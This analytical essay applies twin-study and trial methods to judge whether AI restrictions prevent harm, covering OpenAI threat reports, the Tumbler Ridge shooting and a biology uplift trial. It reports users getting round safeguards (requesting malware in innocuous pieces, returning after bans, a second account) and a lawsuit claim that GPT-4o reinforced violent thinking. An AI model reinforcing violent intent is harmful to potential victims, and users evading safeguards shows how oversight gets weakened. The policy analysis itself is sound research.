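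An earlier study, *Escalation of Drug Use in Early-Onset Cannabis Users vs Co-twin Controls* (Lynskey, Heath and colleagues, 2003), reached a different conclusion. It surveyed 311 Australian twin pairs in which only one twin had used cannabis before age 17. The early user had 2.1 to 5.2 times the co-twin's odds of later using other drugs, becoming dependent on alcohol, or developing a drug problem. Adjusting for conduct disorder, childhood sexual abuse and other known risks barely changed this, and the results did not differ significantly between identical and fraternal pairs.

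The two studies measured different outcomes. The Australian twins, with a median age of 30, reported whether they had ever gone on to other drugs, while the American study measured drug use over the past year in adults aged 25 to 49. Someone who tried cocaine at 19 and then stopped would count as a user of other drugs in the first study but not in the second.

Lynskey and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be the people around early cannabis users, who make other drugs seem less forbidden and easier to get. If the teenager met these people by buying cannabis, keeping cannabis away from the teenager could prevent later drug use. But if they were already friends and supplied all the drugs, removing only the cannabis might change nothing. The co-twin comparison can't distinguish these cases, because in both, one twin has these friends and the other does not.

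### Twins on either side of a law

The same American twins allowed a rarer comparison, between people with and without legal access to cannabis. By the last survey, some US states had legalised recreational cannabis, and in 240 pairs one twin lived in such a state and the other did not. *Recreational cannabis legalization has had limited effects* (Zellers, Ross and colleagues, 2023) found that the twin with legal access used cannabis more often, by 0.11 standard deviations. The difference across individuals was 0.14, so most of it remained within pairs. Residents of legal states also reported more financial distress, but that link disappeared within pairs.

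The twin with legal access had no more symptoms of cannabis use disorder than the other twin. This does not show that access is harmless, because the two studies together imply only a very small effect. If access raises use by 0.11 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of use raises symptoms by about 0.15, then access should raise symptoms by less than 0.02. Zellers and colleagues report standard errors of around 0.03 or 0.04 for differences within pairs, so they could not have detected an effect that small.

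Substitution probably contributed to the small difference in use, because people in the other states could still buy cannabis illegally and most of those states allowed it for medical purposes. The law still had some effect on how much people used, so substitution was incomplete. However, the study can't show how much harm a restriction with no substitutes would prevent.

### Splitting an association with the two-trait twin model

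Co-twin studies get most of their information from pairs whose exposures differ. The bivariate twin model uses all pairs to estimate how much of the correlation between two traits comes from genes, from surroundings that twins share, and from experiences that they don't.

Hart and colleagues illustrate the calculation for a single trait with children's reading fluency, which correlates at 0.84 between identical twins and 0.46 between fraternal twins. Identical twins share twice as much of their genetic variation as fraternal twins do, so doubling the gap between the correlations gives the genetic share of the variation in fluency, 0.76. The rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.08, comes from shared surroundings. The remaining 0.16 of the variation comes from unshared experiences and measurement error.

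For two traits, researchers correlate one twin's exposure with the *other* twin's outcome. Suppose, in an invented example, that having delinquent friends correlates at 0.40 with a teenager's own delinquency. One twin's friends correlate with the other twin's delinquency at 0.30 in identical pairs and 0.18 in fraternal pairs. Then:

Genetic part = 2 × (0.30 − 0.18) = 0.24

Shared-environment part = 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06

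Unshared part = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10

Genes account for 60% of the association, but that 60% isn't necessarily all confounding. If genes lead a teenager to delinquent friends, and those friends then make the teenager more delinquent, the genetic part also includes the friends' influence. Loehlin had this path in mind when he insisted that it matters how genes have their effect. Better friends might therefore change more than the remaining 40% of the association.

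The unshared part is more informative, because neither genes nor upbringing can produce it. Suppose that unshared experiences account for 40% of the variation in friends. An effect of size *b* would add 0.40 × *b* to the unshared part. That part is 0.10, so *b* is 0.25. A comparison of identical twins would give the same number. Friends could therefore account for 0.25 of the 0.40 correlation, or 63%, even though 60% of the correlation is genetic.

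Hart and colleagues cite a twin study in which shared genes accounted for 37% of the association between a chaotic home and poor school results. A calmer home might improve results by more than the remaining 63% suggests if some children's inherited behaviour creates chaos that then disrupts their schoolwork.

### Choosing friends

Friends are the standard case of active correlation, and criminologists have long argued about whether delinquent friends make teenagers delinquent or whether teenagers who are already delinquent become friends. Earlier twin studies found small to moderate heritability for having delinquent friends, according to *Do MZ twins have discordant experiences of friendship?*. As Clark, Durbin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Personality and peer groups in adolescence*, a teenager's genes can't directly change how other people behave, so this heritability suggests that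 the teenager selected those friends or was selected by them.

Another problem is that most studies ask teenagers to describe both their friends and themselves. *An experimental investigation of the influence of deviant peers on own deviancy* warns that such answers may reflect projection, the assumption that one's friends are like oneself. Clark and colleagues reduced this problem by having teachers rate the personalities of 3,762 Minnesota twins, who then described their own friends. Teenagers prone to anger and distress had more antisocial friends, largely because the same genes influenced both. For careless or disagreeable teenagers, both genes and shared surroundings contributed to the link.

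These results limit how much a twin could have been influenced by friends the other twin didn't have. But twins often share friends, and a shared friend's effect would be counted as part of the shared environment. The study is therefore better evidence that selection happens than that friends have no effect.

The disposition that leads people to an exposure is not always genetic, and its source can change. *The contribution of genetic and environmental influences underlying disordered eating* (O'Connor, Burt and colleagues, 2026) studied 833 twin girls aged 8 to 16. Girls with more symptoms of disordered eating had more friends who were preoccupied with weight. Among girls in mid or late puberty, the genetic influences on disordered eating accounted for 37.5% of the variation in such friendships. Among younger girls, the link between disordered eating and these friendships was not genetic,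 and shared environmental influences on disordered eating accounted for 33.3% of the variation.

In both groups, unshared influences on disordered eating accounted for about another fifth of the variation in friends. Some association therefore remained after shared disposition was removed, so friends may well have some influence. The model can't establish this, because the researchers must choose which trait to enter first, and it would fit the data equally well with friends entered before eating.

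### Siblings, adoption and evocative effects

Ordinary siblings are much easier to find than twins. McAdams, Cheesman and Ahmadzadeh (2022), in *Towards a deeper understanding of nature and nurture*, review studies of mothers who were anxious or depressed during one pregnancy but not another. Across families, children exposed to their mother's anxiety or depression in the womb have more emotional and behavioural problems. Between siblings, a difference in this exposure did not clearly predict a difference in problems, but the mother's anxiety or depression after the birth did.

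Sibling comparisons remove passive correlation, since each child receives a random selection of the parents' genes. Evocative correlation remains, because parents may still discipline the more difficult of two brothers more harshly.

McAdams and colleagues describe a study of fraternal twins in which differences in their polygenic scores for body mass index predicted differences in how their parents fed them. Feeding can't change a child's DNA, so the children's inherited tendencies must have influenced the parents.

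When unrelated parents adopt a child, the birth parents provide the genes and the adoptive parents provide the home. If the adoptive parents' harshness is associated with the child's aggression, shared genes can't be the reason, but the child may still have provoked the harshness.

To isolate this evocative effect, researchers measure a trait such as antisocial behaviour in the birth mother and test whether it predicts how harshly the *adoptive* parents treat the child. If it does, the most likely explanation is that the child inherited a difficult temperament and the adoptive parents responded harshly to it. Researchers can then compare children with similar inherited risk to see whether those treated more harshly became more aggressive later.

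This reasoning has two weak points. The birth mother also carried the child, so her drinking or stress during pregnancy could affect the child's temperament. Studies of children conceived from donated eggs, sperm or embryos can help separate genetic from prenatal influences, because the woman who carries the child need not be its genetic mother. Adoption agencies may also place children in homes that resemble their birth families, which could create a link between the birth mother and the adoptive parents without any contribution from the child.

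Adoption studies have nonetheless found effects of the home. According to McAdams and colleagues, mothers' depression predicts emotional and behavioural problems even in children who are not genetically related to them. Passive gene-environment correlation therefore can't explain the whole association, although some children may have contributed to their mothers' depression.

For chatbots, the equivalent of the birth mother's behaviour would be a measure of the user's intent taken before their first chat, when the chatbot's replies could not yet have affected it.

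### The dispute over equal environments

The two-trait model assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the trait. If this is false, the model's estimate of genetic effects also includes the effects of similar treatment.

Fosse, Joseph and Richardson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method*, challenged this assumption for schizophrenia. They collected 24 comparisons from 11 studies of 9,119 twin pairs, covering bullying, abuse, neglect and other childhood trauma. In 23 of the 24, identical twins' experiences were more alike than fraternal twins'. In one British study, the correlation for being bullied was 0.77 between identical twin boys and 0.41 between fraternal twin boys. Since such experiences are associated with schizophrenia, they concluded that the twin method provides no valid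 evidence of genetic effects on it.

Twin researchers usually reply that identical twins have more similar experiences *because* they have the same genes. Twin boys who are both timid, for example, may attract the same bullies, an effect called evocative correlation. Fosse and colleagues reject this explanation for childhood adversity. It is plausible for bullying, but less so for adversity that depends mainly on the adults around the child.

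The dispute matters much more for heritability than for confounding. In the invented example about friends, suppose that half of the gap between identical and fraternal twins comes from more similar treatment. The genetic part then falls from 0.24 to 0.12, and the part from shared surroundings in identical pairs rises from 0.06 to 0.18. The unshared part stays at 0.10, so the estimated effect of friends doesn't change. Comparisons within identical pairs don't depend on the assumption, because everything the twins share, including similar treatment, cancels out.

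### Errors and unshared causes

Measurement error is a more serious problem for those comparisons. Identical twins tend to have similar exposures, so the real difference between them is often small, and mistakes in the data make up a large part of the difference that researchers see. If the errors are random, the share of a true effect that remains within pairs is:

(reliability − twin correlation) / (1 − twin correlation)

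Suppose there is no confounding, a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in its scores is real, and the twins' scores correlate at 0.6. An analysis of the whole sample would find 80% of the true effect, but a comparison within pairs would find only 50%. An analyst who ignored measurement error would wrongly attribute more than a third of the association in the whole sample to confounding.

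Measurement error probably explains only part of the cannabis results. Errors in measuring cannabis use should shrink its association with every outcome by the same proportion. But 43% of the link with cannabis use disorder remained within identical pairs, compared with 16% for other illegal drugs and 11% for legal problems. Such errors can't produce that difference, so unless something else distorts the comparison, shared disposition must explain much of the steeper decline for other drugs and legal problems.

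Unshared confounders can bias the result in the other direction. Something caused one twin to use cannabis at 15 while the other did not, and it may also have caused the later drug use. Comparing twins does not control for a head injury, a new boyfriend or a different class at school. Such differences may matter more than in an ordinary sample, because the comparison removes only the influences that twins share.

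Researchers can adjust for the unshared causes they know about, as Lynskey and colleagues did, but not for the others, so an estimate from identical twins may be above or below the true effect. If the exposure is well measured and the association disappears, a large effect is unlikely. An association that remains is weaker evidence, because an unshared cause may have produced it.

### What polygenic scores miss

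Today's polygenic scores capture only a small part of genetic disposition, so they cannot fully adjust for it in people who have no twin. Pingault and colleagues report that the scores explain 5.5% of the variation in attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, while twin studies estimate its heritability at 76%. For risk taking, which is probably closer to the dispositions behind crime, the figures are 1.6% and 44%.

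The scores can also reflect more than the person's own genes. Parents' genes affect the home they provide, so a child's score for educational success may partly measure the parents' behaviour. McAdams and colleagues describe a study of 68,691 sibling groups in which the heritability of educational attainment, estimated from common DNA differences, fell by 71% when researchers compared siblings only with each other.

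Pingault and colleagues show that adjusting for a score can even make the bias worse. For example, if two confounders push an association in opposite directions and partly cancel out, adjusting for only one removes its offsetting effect on the other's bias. They recommend using outside estimates of heritability to calculate what adjusting for a perfect score would have done. A company with a noisy classifier for harmful intent could try something similar, but it has no equivalent of twin heritability for estimating how much intent the classifier misses.

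### The same user before and after a restriction

For AI companies, the nearest equivalent of a twin comparison is to compare each user with themselves before and after a restriction. As in the study of clarithromycin and heart attacks, lasting traits cancel out. But identical twins live through the same months, while a user's earlier self lived through different ones. For each user:

Change in harm = effect of the restriction + effect of any change in intent + effect of other events

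The comparison gives the effect of the restriction only if the last two terms are zero or the analyst can subtract them. Genetic dispositions come fairly close to meeting this condition. In *Gene–Environment Correlation over Time*, Machlitt-Northen, Keers and colleagues (2022) expected the links between people's surroundings and their polygenic scores for schizophrenia and depression to strengthen with age, as people gained more control over their lives. But most of the links stayed the same across three British cohorts that together covered birth to old age. Harmful intent, by contrast, can appear or fade within a week.

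People's chats look most dangerous when they are at their worst, and many would calm down without being blocked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company blocks 1,000 users when their chats look dangerous, and that 4% of them threaten or attack someone in the month before the block and 2% in the month after. Comparing the two months would suggest that the block prevented 20 incidents, even if the rate would have fallen to 2% without it.

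The bias can also make a helpful block look harmful. If the users were becoming more dangerous, and the rate would have risen to 6% without the block but rose only to 5%, the block prevented 10 incidents. The raw comparison would still show 10 more incidents than before.

Both errors arise because the user's own behaviour triggers the block, which makes it, in the Virginia study's terms, an event the person helped bring about. A limit that starts for everybody on the same day, like OpenAI's limit on details of past mass attacks, is closer to an event outside the user's control, since no single user's intent determines the date. News coverage of a shooting could still change many users' intent at once. An analyst could partly allow for this by subtracting the change among similar users the limit did not affect, such as people who asked about other dangerous subjects.

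Even then, the logs can't show whether a user who stops asking has given up or moved to another chatbot. The harm usually happens offline, and a user who goes to prison for an attack has no comparable period afterwards.

The comparison is also of little use for people who form their intent after the restriction begins. Somebody who decides on an attack in December may have asked ChatGPT only for recipes in October. The analyst needs to know what that person would have done with intent and without the restriction, but the earlier chats show only what they did before either was present.

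## AI companies' misuse records and a school shooting

AI companies hold the logs needed to compare users before and after a restriction, and they publish some of their findings. To estimate how much harm a restriction prevents, an analyst needs the number of users who asked, the number of them who did harm, and a comparison group of similar users who got no answer. The published records usually lack all three.

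### How companies find misuse

OpenAI scans chats and account behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. When the software flags an account, trained reviewers read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, send it on for deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

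The number of bans therefore depends on both how much misuse there is and how well the company detects it. Suppose 1,000 dangerous users behave the same way in spring and summer, but the software catches 20% of them in spring and 40% in summer. Bans would double from 200 to 400 even though misuse hadn't changed.

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, in the first half of 2026 the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases and received 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. Nobody can turn these totals into a rate without knowing how many users the reports concern and how many similar users the software missed.

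### What threat reports contain

Threat reports are mostly case studies of accounts that a company has banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) covers hackers, scam networks, influence operations and accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing such reports in February 2024.

In one case, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that also have innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the developer any ability that wasn't available from public sources.

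In effect, OpenAI is saying that blocking the requests would have been pointless because the substitutes were good enough. That may be right, but OpenAI observed only the requests and the answers. It had to infer what the developer did outside ChatGPT, which it says it could not verify.

AI can also increase harm without giving users new abilities. A group of Chinese-language users, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, mainly used ChatGPT to speed up work they already did, such as writing phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. If this help lets a group send twice as many emails with the same success rate, the group will have about twice as many victims.

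The report is more informative about substitution. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation in 2024, and the people behind it had links to another that Anthropic later found on its model, Claude. They may have switched to Claude after OpenAI banned them, or they may have used both models all along. The Chinese-language group asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that the group went ahead.

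People who misuse AI sometimes use several models together instead of substituting one for another. "Stop News", an influence operation that was probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. If the operation needed both models, a block on either could have disrupted it. OpenAI had banned the operation before, but it returned to ChatGPT. Either its operators still preferred ChatGPT to the alternatives, or getting around the ban was easier than switching.

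These cases show that s, the share of the added risk that users recover elsewhere, is above zero for some operators. They can't show its average, because operators who give up after a ban and operators who move to an unmonitored model both disappear from the record. If 4 out of 40 banned networks reappeared, the other 36 might all have stopped or all have moved.

Many of the requests, such as translating a text or fixing code, look the same whoever makes them. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in a user's activity over time instead of relying on single prompts. This makes sense because a filter that refused all such requests would stop a few criminals but mostly block ordinary users.

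OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This figure is relevant to the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, but it doesn't measure how much harm or good each use does. A successful scam may do much more harm than one correct warning does good.

Later cases include more information about outcomes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI has banned the accounts behind two more influence operations. A Russian one used a fake think tank in Latin America as a front, and an Iranian one got nearly 100 articles published under invented names. Publication is a kind of outcome, but to know what ChatGPT contributed, an analyst would need to know how many articles the Iranian operation would have placed without it and whether they changed any reader's mind.

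| Record | Denominator | Outcome | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2025 threat report | No count of similar accounts that OpenAI missed or left alone | Mostly unknown outside ChatGPT | None |
| Articles placed by the Iranian operation | No count of attempts | Almost 100 articles, effect on readers unknown | None |
| Child exploitation reports, first half of 2026 | No count of users | The material may itself be the harm | None |
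| Police referrals, third quarter of 2026 | No count of accounts reviewed | No breakdown | None |

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Threat reports are one of several sources of evidence. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of malicious use into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

*Plausibility* means that a system can do the harmful task at least once. Developers usually test this before release by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. If they can't get the system to do the task, that is weak evidence of safety, because a better prompt or an extra tool may bring out an ability they missed.

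*Performance* is how well the system does the task, including its reliability, cost and any improvement over other methods. *Observed use* is whether people actually use the system for that purpose, which researchers can learn from company monitoring, journalism and incident databases.

These stages fit different parts of the formula for harm prevented. Red-teaming can show that r, the rise in risk from an answer, might be above zero. Performance tests can help estimate how large r is and whether other tools would do as well. Observed use is mostly evidence about N, the number of people with intent, and q, how many of them ask. It doesn't establish performance, because an attacker can rely on a chatbot that adds nothing. Goldstein and Sastry leave prevention outside their framework, so it has no stage for what users do after a refusal or a ban.

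They also warn of selection effects in observed use, because people who misuse AI try to hide it. Some users in OpenAI's report clearly tried to hide their use. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless users are planning harm. A company detects 10% of the careful users and 60% of the careless ones, so its report covers 70 people, 86% of them careless. If 20% of the careful users and 2% of the careless ones go on to do harm, the rate is 11% among all 200 users but under 5% among those detected.

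The same selection could exaggerate how much the typical dangerous user gains from AI. Careless users may also be novices who depend on the chatbot for things an expert already knows, and a report would then consist mostly of novices' cases.

Journalists and police start with an attack and then look for the attacker's chats. Combining their cases with a company's bans would create the same collider bias as the banned accounts in the worked example, so it wouldn't solve the problem.

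### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, a woman in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. She injured 27 other people and killed herself. 정 (2026) gives this account in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column on the legal questions that followed.

OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers examined it, and the company banned her without telling the police. OpenAI's vice president for global policy later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning at the time (O'Leary, 2026).

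The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. O'Leary's letter confirms that she used a second account, and AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it only after police had announced her name. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, according to a US federal court order, she created the second account after OpenAI removed the first.

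Families of the victims, survivors, the school district and the province have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, McIntyre (2026) reports that there were 41 lawsuits by November. The province wants compensation for its public spending after the attack and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations with a risk of violence.

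OpenAI has held much of the evidence. When British Columbia filed its suit in September, its attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On December 3, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep all the chats sealed. The order makes public the complaints and briefs that draw on the chats, except for specific guidance on weapons and references to third parties. The two sides must still argue over the complete logs. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes the order more broadly, as making the communications public.

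### What the two sides claim

The plaintiffs say OpenAI was negligent in not reporting her. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The plaintiffs blame the company's global affairs team for rejecting that advice, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies it.

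They also say that ChatGPT, especially the GPT-4o version, was a defective product that accepted and reinforced her violent thinking when it should have discouraged it.

These claims involve different causes. If ChatGPT reinforced her thinking, the conversations changed her intent, and the harm that followed would count as an effect of the answers. The claim about the failure to report does not require the answers to have had any effect, because her prompts alone could have given OpenAI information that the police needed.

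OpenAI replies that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares the company to a psychotherapist, because California has long required therapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. Courts could decide the lawsuits on these arguments without determining what caused the attack.

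In its factual defence, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times, Bot Mutiny reports. The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI disputes this. It says she complained about the updates after a series of replies that stayed within ChatGPT's safety limits, and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, by OpenAI's account.

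The number of refusals means little without the number of prompts. If she sent 2,000 prompts, 1,800 refusals would mean that ChatGPT refused 90% of them, but if she sent 20,000, it would have refused only 9%. McIntyre mentions thousands of messages, which is consistent with either figure. The plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of harm through the prompts it answered, and the refusals are not evidence about those.

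The refusals do suggest that she was persistent. In a dataset of many users, her case would also add to the misleading correlation between refusals and violence that arises when a chatbot refuses dangerous users more often.

The drop in use shows only that she used ChatGPT less, but it looks like substitution, and OpenAI's account of what she wrote also suggests this. She may have moved to another chatbot and received the help or encouragement that ChatGPT had stopped giving. She may also have moved and received nothing that mattered, or lost interest in chatbots because she had already made up her mind. ChatGPT's logs alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but records from other services could help.

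### A refusal, a ban or a report

ChatGPT had already refused her many times, so a stricter policy could only have affected the prompts it answered. Refusing those would have prevented the attack only if she needed one of the answers, either for information or because it strengthened her intent. Information is fairly easy to replace, since a website or a rival chatbot may have the same facts. Encouragement over many conversations is harder to find on a website, though another chatbot could offer it. If the plaintiffs are right about reinforcement, refusing her might have achieved more than refusing someone who only wanted facts.

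OpenAI tried to restrict her access by banning her in June, but she used a second account to get around the ban. An effective ban would have kept her off ChatGPT for the last eight months before the attack. Whether that would have changed anything depends on what she learned or felt in those months and how soon she would have turned to another model. A drawback of bans is normally that the company can no longer monitor the user. This ban failed and OpenAI still lost track of her, because it didn't connect the second account to her until after the attack.

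A report to the police could have helped whether or not the chatbot's answers contributed to the harm, and she couldn't have undone it by switching to another chatbot. But the police would still have had to identify her, find grounds to act, and do something whose effect lasted until February. As 정 points out, nobody has yet proved that a report would have stopped the attack. Her intent may also have been weaker in June than in February, which would have made it easier to change but harder for the police to recognise.

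O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its newer criteria, but that is easier to say now that the account's owner is known to have killed eight people. A fairer test would give reviewers a mix of old accounts, including this one, without telling them what the users later did, and count how many they would refer. The new criteria would look precise if reviewers picked this account and 20 others, but if they picked 20,000, the police could not follow up on most of them.

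The lawsuits could also affect what companies record. 정 notes that a company that screens conversations for danger may have more legal responsibility than one that doesn't. If courts treat detection mainly as a source of liability, some companies may screen less, leaving less evidence of misuse.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI changed its referral criteria in the months before the February letter, so a user no longer has to name a target, a method and a time for the company to consider violence imminent. It has since promised Canada a direct contact for its police and better detection of banned users who return. In April it said that it may also ban a user's other accounts, and that a user can appeal.

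The October rules are more specific about content. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks or compare in detail how much harm they caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected a community and how to recognise warning signs. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence. If ChatGPT ends several of a user's chats over a fixation on violence, OpenAI may pause the account.

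Some of these measures depend on what a user asks and others on what OpenAI believes about the user. They also differ in whether they change an answer or do something about the user.

| Measure | What triggers it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail on past mass attacks | The subject of the prompt | The answer |
| Less practical detail on weapons for teenagers | The subject and the user's predicted age | The answer |
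| More cautious replies after warning signs | The user's recent chats | The answer |
| Ending a chat | Signs of fixation on violence | The conversation |
| Pausing or banning an account | Repeated fixation or a breach of the rules | The person's access |
| Alert to a parent | OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence | What the family knows |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk to others | What the police know |

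Someone who wants to imitate an earlier killer can still read news reports, so limiting answers about past attacks may achieve little even if the details matter. But collecting scattered details takes longer than asking ChatGPT to assemble them, and a user whose intent is brief may not bother.

ChatGPT gives more cautious replies to users who already look dangerous, so a simple comparison would tend to make those replies look ineffective. The limit for teenagers avoids part of this problem. Users just under and just over 18 probably have similar intentions on average, but ChatGPT will give them different answers about weapons. If OpenAI could see later violence, it could compare the two groups. However, the law also lets people buy more things at 18, which could distort the result. OpenAI predicts age from signals such as behaviour, which may also reflect intent, so the comparison would have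 to use real ages.

### More than 200 police referrals

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's announcement of its referrals in the third quarter of 2026 links to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference, but doesn't break the referrals down by place or result. The two successes are encouraging, but readers can't tell from them how often the police found nothing or arrived too late.

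The harm that referrals prevent depends on a different formula from the one for a block:

Harm prevented = referrals × chance of harm without police action × share of that harm the police prevent

Suppose the police receive referrals for 200 users in a quarter. If 5% of those users would otherwise have attacked someone, and the police prevent half of those attacks, the referrals prevent 5 attacks. If only 0.5% would have attacked anyone, the same 200 referrals prevent half an attack on average, and officers investigate 199 people who would have done nothing.

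This formula has no term for substitution because the police act on the person, wherever that person goes for answers next. Substitution can still reduce the number of referrals, because someone who switches to a model running on a home computer before OpenAI notices anything will never be among the 200.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and relevant data. The most valuable addition would be data on what later happened to users who narrowly missed the threshold for referral and to those OpenAI referred. If OpenAI ranks cases consistently, users just above and just below the threshold should be similar, so a difference in later violence could be attributed to the referrals.

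One quarter would probably not be enough. With 200 users in each group and the more optimistic of the invented rates, there would be 5 attacks among the referred users and 10 among the others, a difference chance could easily produce. Eight quarters at the same rates would give 40 and 80, which would be hard to attribute to chance. OpenAI would also need the police to tell it what happened to people in both groups, including those it had decided not to report.

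## Randomised trials of AI assistance

In chat logs, bans and even twin studies, people decide for themselves what to ask or try. In a randomised trial, researchers recruit volunteers and use something like a coin toss to determine who gets the AI system. A coin toss can't depend on anyone's intent or upbringing, so the arrow from disposition to exposure disappears from the causal graph. Disposition still affects the outcome, but on average it does so equally in both groups. The same is true of causes that identical twins don't share, such as a bad month, and of causes nobody has thought of. Any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, as when one group happens to contain more able people. A confidence interval shows how large an effect in either direction would still be compatible with the data.

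In the invented example of a chatbot with 100,000 users, askers did harm about 38 times as often as non-askers, although the answers had no effect. Suppose the company blocks risky prompts for a random half of all accounts. Each half includes about 500 users with harmful intent, and its users cause about 30 harms, so the ratio of harm rates between the halves is 1. In the version where answers increase harm, users cause 39 harms in the unblocked half and 30 in the blocked half. Doubling the difference of 9 gives 18, the number of harms that blocking risky prompts for everyone would prevent.

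But a difference between 39 and 30 could easily be due to chance. The company would need nearly 700,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would also have to keep answering dangerous prompts for half of those users, and find out which users in both groups hurt somebody. Researchers therefore usually study whether volunteers can complete a task, which is a more common and less serious outcome.

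Randomised trials measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources open to them. Uplift helps to estimate r in the formula for harm prevented, but it isn't the same as r, because completing a task does harm only if the person also wants to misuse the result and manages everything else an attack requires. Since the comparison group can usually search the web, s should cover only the substitutes that this group lacked, mainly other AI systems.

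### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind in biology ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

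The trial mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. It used a low-risk virus that cannot replicate on its own. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The trial had only nine successes, too few to settle much. If the true success rate for novices with only the internet is 6.6%, the interval is consistent with a rate anywhere from under 2% to about 17% for novices with AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Because success was rarer than planned, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

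The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the interval. But r is a difference between probabilities, and the trial is more informative about that difference. The forecasters' figures imply a rise of 15 percentage points, while the upper end of the interval corresponds to a rise of about 11 points.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

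| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Cell culture shows the largest difference, 68.8% against 55.3%, which just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. However, people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in. If AI kept some determined people from giving up, for example, the people remaining in the two groups would differ in disposition, and randomisation would no longer make the groups comparable. The groups lost similar numbers of people, 13 and 12, which is reassuring,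 but they may have lost different kinds of people.

Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because people who get far with a task count at every step along the way. AI seems likely to provide a modest benefit rather than a very large one.

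The participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether AI helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

### Why novices gained more on screen

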